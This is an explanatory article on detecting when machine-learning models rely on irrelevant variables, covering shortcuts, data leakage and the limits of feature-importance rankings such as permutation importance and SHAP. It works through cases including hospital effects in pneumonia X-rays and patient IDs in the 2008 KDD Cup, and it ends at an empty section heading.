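# Detecting when a model relies on a variable that experts know to be irrelevant

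## Irrelevant variables, shortcuts and leakage

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. The model's inputs, called features, can be columns in a table, regions of an image, words, or concepts represented inside a neural network. The quantity the model estimates is the target, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Developers fit the model on training data, where they know the target, and then score it on held-out test data, which are cases they kept out of the fitting. A good held-out score is the usual evidence that the model learned a general pattern rather than just memorising its examples.

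A model can get that score by using a variable that should have nothing to do with the task, such as a patient's ID number or a hospital's mark on an X-ray. One way to catch this is to give every feature an importance score (a number for how much it matters to the model or to its accuracy), rank the features by that number, and ask experts whether any near the top don't belong. This check depends on someone's judgement that a variable is irrelevant, and a variable can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another.

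Researchers commonly call it "Clever Hans" behaviour when a model gets its answers from an unintended cue. Hans was a horse in early-1900s Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

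### What "irrelevant" can mean

A variable is associated with the target if knowing its value changes the odds of the target, and anyone with the data can check that. Plenty of variables that sound irrelevant pass the check. A patient's ID number carries information about cancer if the oncology clinic issued its numbers in one block. (A variable with no association of its own can also improve a model, by cancelling noise in another feature; statisticians call it a suppressor variable.)

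Causation is a stricter criterion. A variable causes the target if changing the variable would change the target, and statisticians define a correlation without such a link as spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example that shows why this is a poor test of what a model may use. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tides would not change the brightness, so the correlation between them is spurious. Yet a model that predicts tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well, and would continue to do so. Diagnosis also often relies on symptoms that do not cause the disease, such as a cough in a patient with pneumonia.

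Usually, the more pressing question is whether the association will hold where the model is used. Many researchers mean something like this by "spurious correlation". Bell and Wang classified 287 machine-learning papers on the subject, some of which fell into more than one category. The largest group, 126 papers (44%), objected to correlations that fail on new data, while 104 objected to features that are not relevant to the task, 80 to harmful correlations and 53 to ones a human would not use. Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. An expert who strikes out a variable as irrelevant may mean any of these, so it helps to ask which.

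Whether a variable is irrelevant depends on how the model will be used. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A tube is a good sign of a collapsed lung in archived X-rays, probably at most hospitals. But emergency patients who have not yet been treated have no tube, so a model that relies on it may miss their collapsed lungs.

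Whether a variable is irrelevant also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the bird's appearance is spurious. This correlation exists outside the dataset because waterbirds do live near water. Other correlations are accidents of how the data were collected. For example, if one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the rest, the signature would predict the label too.

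All of these are facts about a variable and a setting, whereas reliance on the variable is a fact about a given model. An auditor can test for reliance by changing the feature, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. Steinmann and colleagues use "spurious correlation" for a relationship in the data and "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on one. An audit needs to examine both the variable and the model. A model may ignore a hospital mark that would have raised its score, in which case there is nothing to fix. It may also rely heavily on a feature that surprises the expert but remains predictive wherever anyone uses the model.

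### A formal definition

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature by what changes between training and use. Split the model's input into core features and a remainder, and write y for the target. The remainder is spurious if both of these hold:

- in the training data, P(y | core, remainder) ≠ P(y | core)
- in deployment, P(y | core, remainder) = P(y | core)

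In the training data, a spurious feature carries information about the target that the core features lack, but it carries no such information where the model is used. Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on such a feature.

Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which of several optimisation algorithms will do best on a given problem. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values they sample, so the exact sizes of the values cannot affect how they perform. The researchers stretched the values of the test problems without changing their order. A model with the full set of features had an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that the stretching does not change scored 0.45 on both. This case is unusually clean because irrelevance follows from how the algorithms work and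 does not have to be judged, as it usually does in medicine or law.

Read strictly, the definition is narrower than common usage. It excludes associations that weaken in deployment without vanishing. It also excludes the background in the bird photographs, because the bird alone determines the label and the background adds no information once the bird is known, even in training. Models still rely on the background, which Steinmann and colleagues attribute partly to a bias in training towards patterns that are easier to learn. The definition fits such cases only if "core" means the incomplete information that the model extracts from the bird.

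In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) start from the model's behaviour instead. They take pairs of cases that differ in one feature and agree in another, and compare how often the model gives both cases the same answer with how often the two truly share a label. Feature α is a shortcut relative to feature β if the model wrongly separates pairs that differ in α more than pairs that differ in β. This can be measured on a trained model, but Li and colleagues also prove that, if a core feature exists, any model whose accuracy is above zero but below perfect has some shortcut relative to it. Finding a shortcut in their sense therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on hospital marks or only makes ordinary mistakes. The deployment-based definition is more useful for an audit, provided someone specifies the deployment.

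### Two hospitals

A common metric for yes-or-no targets is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an expected AUC of 0.5.

Suppose developers pool patients from two hospitals. Hospital A contributes 400 patients, of whom 30% are ill, and hospital B contributes 600, of whom 5% are ill. Hospital A therefore has 120 ill and 280 well patients, and hospital B has 30 ill and 570 well. A model that uses only the hospital gives every patient from A a risk of 0.30 and every patient from B a risk of 0.05. Calculating its AUC involves pairing each of the 150 ill patients with each of the 850 well ones.

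| Ill patient from | Well patient from | Pairs | Ill patient's score is | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 120 × 570 = 68,400 | higher | 68,400 |
| A | A | 120 × 280 = 33,600 | tied | 16,800 |
| B | B | 30 × 570 = 17,100 | tied | 8,550 |
| B | A | 30 × 280 = 8,400 | lower | 0 |
| Total | | 127,500 | | 93,750 |

The AUC is 93,750 / 127,500, or about 0.735. Within each hospital, every pair is tied and the AUC is 0.5, so the model can't help a doctor at hospital A decide which of two patients to see first.

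An ordinary held-out test cannot reveal this. If the developers keep back a random fifth of the patients, they can expect about 80 from A, 24 of them ill, and 120 from B, 6 of them ill. These proportions match the training data, so the AUC stays at about 0.735. Cross-validation, which repeats the split until every patient has been in a test set once, gives much the same result. These procedures catch a model that has memorised its training patients, but this model has learned a pattern that holds across the whole pool, including the test patients. At a third hospital, where all patients share one mark, its AUC would be 0.5. If the illness rates at A and B changed places, it would be 0.31, worse than guessing.

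The model can legitimately use the hospital to predict risk if the developers will only ever use the model at hospitals A and B, the rates do not change, and the developers need a single ranking of all the patients. Under these conditions, the hospital does not meet the formal definition of a spurious feature.

Zech and colleagues found a real case of this in chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on pooled held-out images. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Networks trained on only one hospital's images scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH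 when tested on images from the same hospital, so pooling the data did little to improve the model's ability to detect pneumonia within a hospital.

A pooled AUC can exceed the AUC within each hospital because so many of the pairs span two hospitals (60% in the worked example). *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows that the overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs within each group and the AUCs for pairs that span two groups.

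The images served as a proxy for the hospital, meaning a feature that carries information about another variable, although the X-ray network was not given the hospital as a separate input. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. To test whether the difference in illness rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on Indiana images. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the direction of the changes is hard to explain without the difference in illness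 rates.

The same arithmetic works for any number of sources. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, applied it to five collections of recordings with 590 speakers in total and rates of depression from 11% to 52%. Knowing only which collection a recording came from gives an AUC of 0.697. They warn against subtracting this figure from a model's score, because it measures the opportunity for a shortcut, not how much a model uses it. To investigate that use, they ran an experiment with one speech model, WavLM-Base, whose pooled AUC exceeded its AUC on entirely unseen collections by 0.206. When they resampled the speakers so that every collection had the same rate of depression, the gap shrank to 0.023. Dropping a similar number of speakers without evening out the rates left the gap almost unchanged.

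### Leakage

The usual definition of leakage comes from *Leakage in data mining* (2012). Leakage occurs when the data contain information about the target that "should not be legitimately available". It concerns how information reached the model during development, and so whether the test score is trustworthy, while shortcut learning concerns what the finished model relies on.

Leakage and shortcuts can each occur alone. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), on brain scans, lists adjacent slices from one patient's examination that fall on both sides of the split between training and test data. This leakage inflates the score, but a ranking of the features may show nothing unusual. The bird photographs involve a shortcut without leakage, because new photographs will also have backgrounds, which are a legitimate input to the model.

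Shortcuts and leakage often coincide. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) deals with models that predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunals from case texts. Some of these texts contain phrases that reveal the outcome. Such phrases are leakage because nobody would have them before the ruling, and a model that relies on them has learned a shortcut.

Researchers disagree about what separates leakage from a shortcut. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) classes training on a feature that will be missing in deployment as leakage because it inflates the performance estimate, though the paper accepts that such a model could count as having learned the wrong thing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage more broadly, to include any spurious relationship that arises from how researchers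 collected, sampled or processed the data. They therefore count the pneumonia result of Zech and colleagues as leakage, while acknowledging that earlier work did not treat sampling bias this way. Under the older definition, the traces a hospital leaves in an X-ray are only a shortcut, because they are still available when the model is used.

Using the wide definition, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running survey had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan divide most kinds of leakage into subtypes, but not the use of illegitimate features, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires domain knowledge and depends on the problem. Their example is a model that predicts high blood pressure from data that includes the use of blood-pressure drugs. In the data, drug use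 looks like any other very good predictor, so recognizing the leakage requires knowing that doctors prescribe the drugs after the diagnosis.

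## How feature rankings are computed and what they measure

An expert can pick out the blood-pressure drugs only if they appear high enough in the list, and their position depends on the importance score. Some scores measure only how much the model relies on a feature. Others measure how much the feature improves the model's accuracy, so a feature usually scores well only if the model uses it and it is informative. One common score also assigns importance to features that the model ignores.

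### Linear coefficients

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, called a coefficient, and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + β1·x1 + β2·x2 + … + βd·xd

The coefficient βj measures reliance directly, since it is the change in the output when xj rises by one unit and everything else stays fixed. But its size depends on the units of xj. Measuring age in decades instead of years makes the coefficient ten times larger. Analysts therefore usually standardise the features (rescale them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1) before ranking them by the absolute size of their coefficients.

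A feature can have a large coefficient without being informative. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which x1 and x2 are identical, neither is related to the target, and the model is f = x1 − x2. The coefficients are 1 and −1, but the model outputs zero for every real case.

### Impurity and gain in tree models

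A decision tree sorts cases into groups by testing one feature at a time, and bases its prediction for each case on the training cases in the same group. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

The score built into most tree software credits a feature with the improvement at every split that uses it. For a yes-or-no target, a common measure of how mixed a group is is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive cases. A split of n cases into a left and a right group reduces the impurity by

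impurity(all) − (n_left / n)·impurity(left) − (n_right / n)·impurity(right)

A feature's score in each tree is the sum of these reductions over all the splits that use it, with each split weighted by the share of training cases that reach it. The feature's overall score is the average of its scores across the trees.

In the two-hospital example, 15% of the 1,000 patients are ill, so the impurity is 0.255. Splitting by hospital leaves an impurity of 0.42 at hospital A and 0.095 at hospital B, for an average of 0.225 weighted by hospital size. The split therefore reduces impurity by 0.030, which is added to the hospital variable's score. Boosting software often reports "gain" instead, which similarly adds up reductions in the training loss (the measure of error that training minimises).

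A high score of either kind means that the model used the feature to fit its training data, but some of that fit may be to noise, so the feature may not be informative. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) notes that the scores are also biased towards features with many possible split points. A patient's ID number, for example, offers a possible split between almost any two patients, while the hospital variable offers only one. The ID number can collect many small reductions in impurity by chance, so in an audit, its appearance near the top of an impurity ranking is weaker evidence of a real shortcut than it looks.

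### Permutation importance

Permutation importance can be computed on held-out data and works for any model. The analyst measures the model's loss, shuffles one feature's values among the cases while leaving everything else in place, and measures the loss again with the same model. The score is the increase:

PI(j) = average of L(y, f(x with xj shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x))

Here L is the loss for one case, such as the squared error. For a metric like the AUC, where higher is better, the score is how much the metric drops after shuffling. The model that uses only the hospital has a pooled AUC of about 0.735, and shuffling the hospital lowers it to 0.5 on average, so the score is 0.235. If every test patient came from hospital A, shuffling would change nothing and the score would be zero, even though the model relies entirely on the hospital.

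On held-out data, a high score usually means that the model uses the feature and that the feature improves its predictions. If a model has fitted noise and given a nonzero coefficient to a feature unrelated to the target, shuffling that feature only replaces uninformative values with other uninformative values. The expected score is therefore zero, even though the model relies on the feature.

Conversely, a feature with no association of its own with the target can get a high score. Ewald and colleagues describe a target that is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is informative, but together they determine the target, so shuffling either one reduces a perfect model to chance. They also give the example of f = x1 − x2, where x1 and x2 are copies of each other. Shuffling x1 stops the copies from cancelling and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3 (if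 each variable has a variance of 1). The score of 2 comes entirely from error that the shuffling introduced, since x1 never helped the model. Suppressor variables can also score highly.

Several variants measure whether a feature adds anything to the others. Conditional permutation importance replaces xj with values that are plausible given the case's other features. Leave-one-covariate-out retrains the model without the feature and measures how much worse it performs. Both give a feature a low score if the other features can substitute for it.

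Relative feature importance lets the analyst choose which features to condition on. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, notes that conditioning on no features gives ordinary permutation importance and conditioning on all the others gives conditional permutation importance. An auditor could condition on the core features alone, which comes close to testing the training-data half of the formal definition of a spurious feature.

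### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are features and the winnings are the difference between one case's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP is the best-known software for computing them.

The method needs a value v(S) for every set of features S, which stands for the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature j, written φj, is the average of what j adds to v over all the orders in which the features could become known. With d features in total, this is

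φj = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The values for one case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. To rank features for a whole model, analysts usually average the absolute values over many cases.

The formula does not specify how to treat the features outside S. Interventional SHAP fills them in with values from other cases, even when those values don't fit the known ones. Conditional SHAP averages only over values that tend to occur with the known ones. The two methods give the same values when the features are independent but can differ widely otherwise.

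Take a model f = x1, and let x1 and x2 be standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.8. The model ignores x2. The conditional values are:

- v(nothing known) = 0
- v(x1 known) = x1
- v(x2 known) = 0.8·x2, the expected value of x1 given x2
- v(both known) = x1

x2 adds 0.8·x2 if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4·x2, which leaves x1 − 0.4·x2 for x1. In the interventional form, knowing x2 does not change the values used for x1, so v(x2 known) = 0. As a result, x2, which the model ignores, gets zero, and x1 gets the full x1.

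This difference also affects the ranking. The mean absolute conditional value is about 0.32 for x2 and 0.58 for x1, so x2 gets more than half the importance of x1 even though the model uses only x1. If x2 is a spurious feature, an auditor who reads its score as reliance will wrongly conclude that the model depends on it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a similar example with two binary features to argue that the interventional form is the right one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they took a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each form, and set the features to their average values in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because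 some features that the conditional form ranked highly had little effect on the output. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it assigned some importance to relevant genes that the model had dropped.

The interventional form is the natural choice for a reliance audit because the audit concerns the model. A high interventional value means that the model uses the feature, but not that the feature is informative about the target, because the calculation does not use the target. A high conditional value means that the feature is informative about the model's output, whether or not the model uses it.

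One advantage of the conditional form for auditors is that it can assign importance to a variable the model was never given. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health-survey data without body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that this can help detect an undesirable proxy, as in redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood in place of race.

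But a variable can get such credit even if the model uses no proxy for it. If an auditor added the hospital as an extra variable to the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, the hospital would get credit even with a network that recognised only genuine signs of pneumonia. Those signs were more common at Mount Sinai, so knowing the hospital would help to predict the network's output.

### Duplicate features

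For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch show that the expected permutation importance, with squared error as the loss, has a simple form. Per case, it is

PI(j) = 2·βj²·variance(xj)

The factor of 2 is there because the original and shuffled values both vary, so their difference has twice the variance of either. If x1 is standardised and the model is f = 2·x1, the score is 2 × 4 × 1 = 8.

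Adding a feature x2 that nearly duplicates x1 and changing the model to f = x1 + x2 leaves the predictions almost the same, but each feature now has a coefficient of 1 and a score of 2. An unrelated standardised feature with a coefficient of 1.2 scores 2.88, so it would rank below x1 in the first model but above both copies in the second. If the model spreads the signal evenly over k copies, each scores 8/k², or 0.08 for ten copies.

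The other scores respond differently. (The SHAP figures assume a Gaussian x1.)

| Score | x1 in f = 2·x1 | Each near-copy in f = x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 1 |
| Interventional SHAP, mean absolute value | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 8 | near 0 |
| Increase in loss after retraining without it | 4 | near 0 |

Several features often carry the same spurious signal. A hospital's identity may be recoverable from the scanner model, the ward code, the first digits of the patient ID and the units in which the laboratory reports its results. A model could depend heavily on the hospital without any of these columns ranking high enough for an expert to see it. Shuffling x1 and x2 together, so that each case receives both values from the same other case, brings the score back to 8. The auditor therefore needs to find groups of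 related features and score each group as a unit.

### Impossible records

Shuffling a feature also breaks its links with the others. Hooker and Mentch mention a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from gamma-ray astronomy, in which the density of a recorded flash of light is calculated from its brightness, width and length. Shuffling the density alone therefore creates flashes whose measurements contradict each other. The model saw nothing like such records in training, so it has to extrapolate.

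Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between features affects their rankings. They simulated a target from ten features with known coefficients, five of them equal to 1, and trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases. When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave x1 and x2, which both had a coefficient of 1, a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks ranked these two above the other features with the same coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order.

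A simpler simulation shows how this can produce a false alarm. The target was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. No training case combined a high x1 with a low x2. For such a combination, a forest averages training cases from both ends of the data, depending on where each tree split. Its output there varies with x2, so x2 gets some importance. In a sense the forest relies on x2, but mostly for cases that would never arise in practice. Neural networks failed in a different way, as 100 networks trained on this kind of data gave very different predictions for the missing combinations.

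A feature's permutation score falls when other features duplicate its information, and it can rise when permuting the feature forces the model to extrapolate. An auditor therefore cannot know in advance whether a correlated feature's score is too high or too low.

Interventional SHAP has the same weakness, because it also combines values from different cases. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in a standard dataset of Boston house values. One house had a market value of $8,800 and a predicted value of $6,000, but the SHAP value for its property tax rate was $448,000. The calculation had used predictions for impossible houses, including one of about −$1 million. The model, a linear regression with interaction terms, predicted the values of real houses better than the neural network or the random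 forest they trained for comparison.

### Restricted permutations

Hooker and Mentch recommended conditional permutation or retraining, which keep the evaluation close to real data. Conditional permutation requires a model of how each feature depends on the others, and Borgonovo and colleagues proposed two ways to build one. Both begin by replacing each feature's values with the values at the same ranks in a normal distribution.

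One method then predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the results to the original scale. The other generates the new values with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations. In theory, both methods produce realistic records if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after rescaling.

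Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with a correlation of 0.9. In this setting, x1 and x2 each have a true conditional importance of 0.033, compared with 0.167 when they are independent. Both methods came close to the true values for linear models and neural networks but were more erratic for random forests.

In the linear regression for the Boston houses, ordinary permutation ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220. Shuffling only the prediction errors reduced that score to 0.72, and the tax rate and access to highways then ranked highest. The knockoff method reduced it only to 54, which suggests that some extrapolation remained. The random forest's scores changed much less, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

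These methods also change what the score measures. A restricted permutation measures only what a feature adds to the others, so the true score of x1 in the simulation falls by 80% even though its coefficient is still 1. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) consider this drop just as concerning as extrapolation. Their alternative makes small changes to a feature, each close to real cases, and adds up the effects on the output along paths through the data. In their tests, its rankings resembled those of ordinary permutation and SHAP when correlations were mild, and were more reliable when correlations were strong.

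Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two scores based on small local changes. One gave values and a ranking that were far from the truth. The other ranked x1 and x2 equal to the independent features with the same coefficient. This ranking correctly reflects how much the model relies on x1 and x2, though not how much unique information they carry.

Deflation is probably the more serious error in an audit, because nobody will examine a shortcut with a score near zero, while a follow-up test can clear a feature that was flagged wrongly. It therefore makes sense to start with a score that shared information does not lower, then calculate a conditional score for the features near the top. A large gap between the two scores suggests duplicates, extrapolation or both.

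### Unstable and conflicting rankings

Rankings also vary by chance. Shuffling is random, and SHAP software estimates its values from a sample of feature sets and a sample of reference cases, except for some kinds of model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same models and cases with different samples of 100 reference cases. For a neural network trained on one credit dataset, the most important feature for an applicant differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs.

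The scores themselves had changed little by the usual measure of distance. When several scores are nearly tied, small changes can reorder them. The rankings were for individual applicants, and averaging over many cases should remove much of the noise from a ranking for the whole model.

Feature rankings can also change when a model is retrained. *Local MDI+* (2025) reports that random forests trained on the same data with different random seeds rank features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features. Two of the features, the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei, had a correlation of 0.98, and 48% of model pairs ranked them in opposite orders. Two other features had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order differed in only 2% of pairs.

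When the researchers tested SHAP and permutation importance on the same dataset, 41% of all feature pairs swapped places in more than a tenth of comparisons with SHAP, and 91% did so with permutation importance. Some of this instability came from using a different test set for each model. In the main experiment, using the same test set for every model reduced the share of unstable SHAP pairs from 37% to 23%.

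Caraker and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that this instability is unavoidable for strongly correlated features. Suppose two equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders. A method that always puts the same feature first must contradict one of the models. So no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties.

One response is to average the scores over many models and report ties. Averaging brought the rate of swaps below 1% in simulations with 25 models, but only reduced it from 45% to 30% for the perimeter and area of the nuclei. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) combines the models' predictions first and then scores the combined model, which gave more stable rankings across data splits than averaging separate scores. With either approach, auditors still need to examine the deployed model. If one feature in a correlated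 pair is legitimate and the other is spurious, the deployed model may rely on the spurious one even though the average is a tie. A retrained version may rely on a different feature than the original did, so it needs its own audit.

Different methods can rank the same model's features differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement). Ewald and colleagues found that permuting a feature and retraining without it gave different orderings of the main predictors of daily bicycle rentals. For hourly rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they retrained the model after shuffling its values.

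Much of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. A fitted model may rely heavily on temperature even if the season and the time of day could replace it. Sarpong and Commey advise treating a disagreement between two methods as real only after checking that both explain the same output, use the same features and handle missing features the same way, and then measuring the sampling error in each.

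Statistical methods can also quantify the uncertainty in a ranking. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) calculates confidence intervals for all the ranks at once, so a report can state, for example, that a feature lies between third and ninth place. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests whether the top features would stay the same with unlimited sampling. Such tests are useful for audits because experts often look only at the top of the list, and a feature just below the cut-off may be there by chance.

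### What to record about the score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use SHAP and similar methods. An auditor looking for spurious features needs a record of at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, and the output or loss that the score refers to (a probability, its log-odds, the squared error or the AUC)
- the cases used to compute the score, where they came from, and whether the model was trained on them
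- the name of the score and how it treats a missing or shuffled feature, including the reference cases for SHAP and the sampling method for a conditional score
- how the features were scaled and grouped, and which ones are strongly correlated
- the number of repeats, the random seeds, and how much the ranks varied between repeats and between retrained models

For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the importance of the whole group, warning that the order within it is unstable, and estimating how often that order changes. It is easy to leave out where the test cases came from, but without this information, a reader who sees a score of zero for the hospital variable cannot tell whether the model ignores it or all the test patients came from the same hospital.

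## Leakage revealed by a feature that should not predict

When an odd feature ranks near the top, the auditor needs to know whether the model should have had access to it. *Leakage in data mining* treats this as a question of legitimacy, which for a forecast depends mainly on what people know at the moment of prediction. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) state the rule in *Medical Data Mining*. If a model predicts the outcome of case x at time t(x), and that outcome is settled later, at t(x) + Δt, then every value in x must have been observed by t(x) and not changed by later events.

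This rule does not depend on whether a variable has a plausible connection to the outcome. The number of days people miss from work is a good and obvious predictor of illness, but they miss those days because they are ill. mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), a blog post on a lecture by Claudia Perlich, gives a similar example from online retail. A model meant to find big spenders relied on whether an order had free shipping, which customers got because they had spent a lot.

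The lecture also described a model that predicted which customers bought jewellery, and did very well by picking those whose recorded purchases added up to zero. That feature made no sense as a predictor, and it exposed a mistake in how the data had been prepared. The people who prepared it had removed all the jewellery purchases but kept only customers who had bought something, so anyone with a total of zero must have bought only jewellery.

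### Patient IDs in the 2008 KDD Cup

Siemens Medical Solutions supplied the data for the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. The data came from the breast X-rays of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. The company's software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in the images and described each with 117 numbers, whose meaning the company did not explain. Contestants had to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. In a second task, they had to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer.

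*Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) describes the method that won both tasks. The winners plotted the spots against the patient ID and found that the IDs fell into three widely separated ranges. The highest range split again, because all 18 of its cancer patients had IDs near its lower end, along with only three healthy patients.

| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
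|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |
| (of these) up to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| (of these) above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

If a model's only input were which of the four final ranges a patient belonged to, its AUC on the training patients would be about 0.95, by the same arithmetic as in the two-hospital example. The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so a held-out score did not reveal the leakage.

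Perlich and colleagues guessed that Siemens had merged data from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre where few patients had cancer and a treatment centre where many did. The organisers later explained they had combined examples from different time periods to get more positive cases. Either way, the ID indicated which batch a patient came from, and the batches had very different rates of cancer.

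The ID made only a modest difference to the first task. In the winners' tests, adding the ID range to a linear model raised its score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, out of a possible 0.1. The effect on the second task was much larger. When models without the ID ranked patients from healthiest to sickest, a patient with cancer typically appeared within the first 200 or so. With the ID, the first patient with cancer appeared at around 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin.

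Deleting the patient ID or renumbering the patients at random would have hidden the leak without fixing it. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict the patient's ID range from the 117 image features, using only spots that were not cancerous. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. Since none of these spots was cancerous, the model must have picked up other differences between the batches, such as the calibration of the machines. The researchers concluded that every contestant had probably benefited from the leak unknowingly and that all the reported scores were likely inflated. When a student at Perlich's lecture suggested random renumbering, Perlich pointed out that patients from the same source could have other things in common.

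An importance ranking would probably not have included the ID, because developers don't usually give IDs to a model. The winners found the pattern by exploring the data with few preconceptions, which Rosset and colleagues call "something of a lost art". An auditor can get some of the same benefit by fitting a separate trial model that includes IDs, file names and row numbers. Impurity is a poor importance score for these columns because it is biased towards ID numbers.

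### When an ID could be legitimate

Rosset and colleagues argue that whether the ID counts as leakage depends on how patients came to be in each group. If a patient was in the low range because she had cancer, the ID is a consequence of the outcome and using it breaks the timing rule. They thought this was probably what had happened. But the groups might have been regions with different cancer rates. A model for use across those regions could then legitimately use the difference, although Rosset and colleagues would rather give it a direct measure of the cause than a range of ID numbers.

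Perlich said in the lecture that a model based on patient ID is useless if a new patient's ID falls outside all the known ranges, but that using the ID may be the best approach if the numbering scheme is still in force. Whether the column is legitimate therefore depends on how the IDs were assigned, and someone has to find that out because an expert can't tell from the data or the ranking.

### A deleted diagnosis

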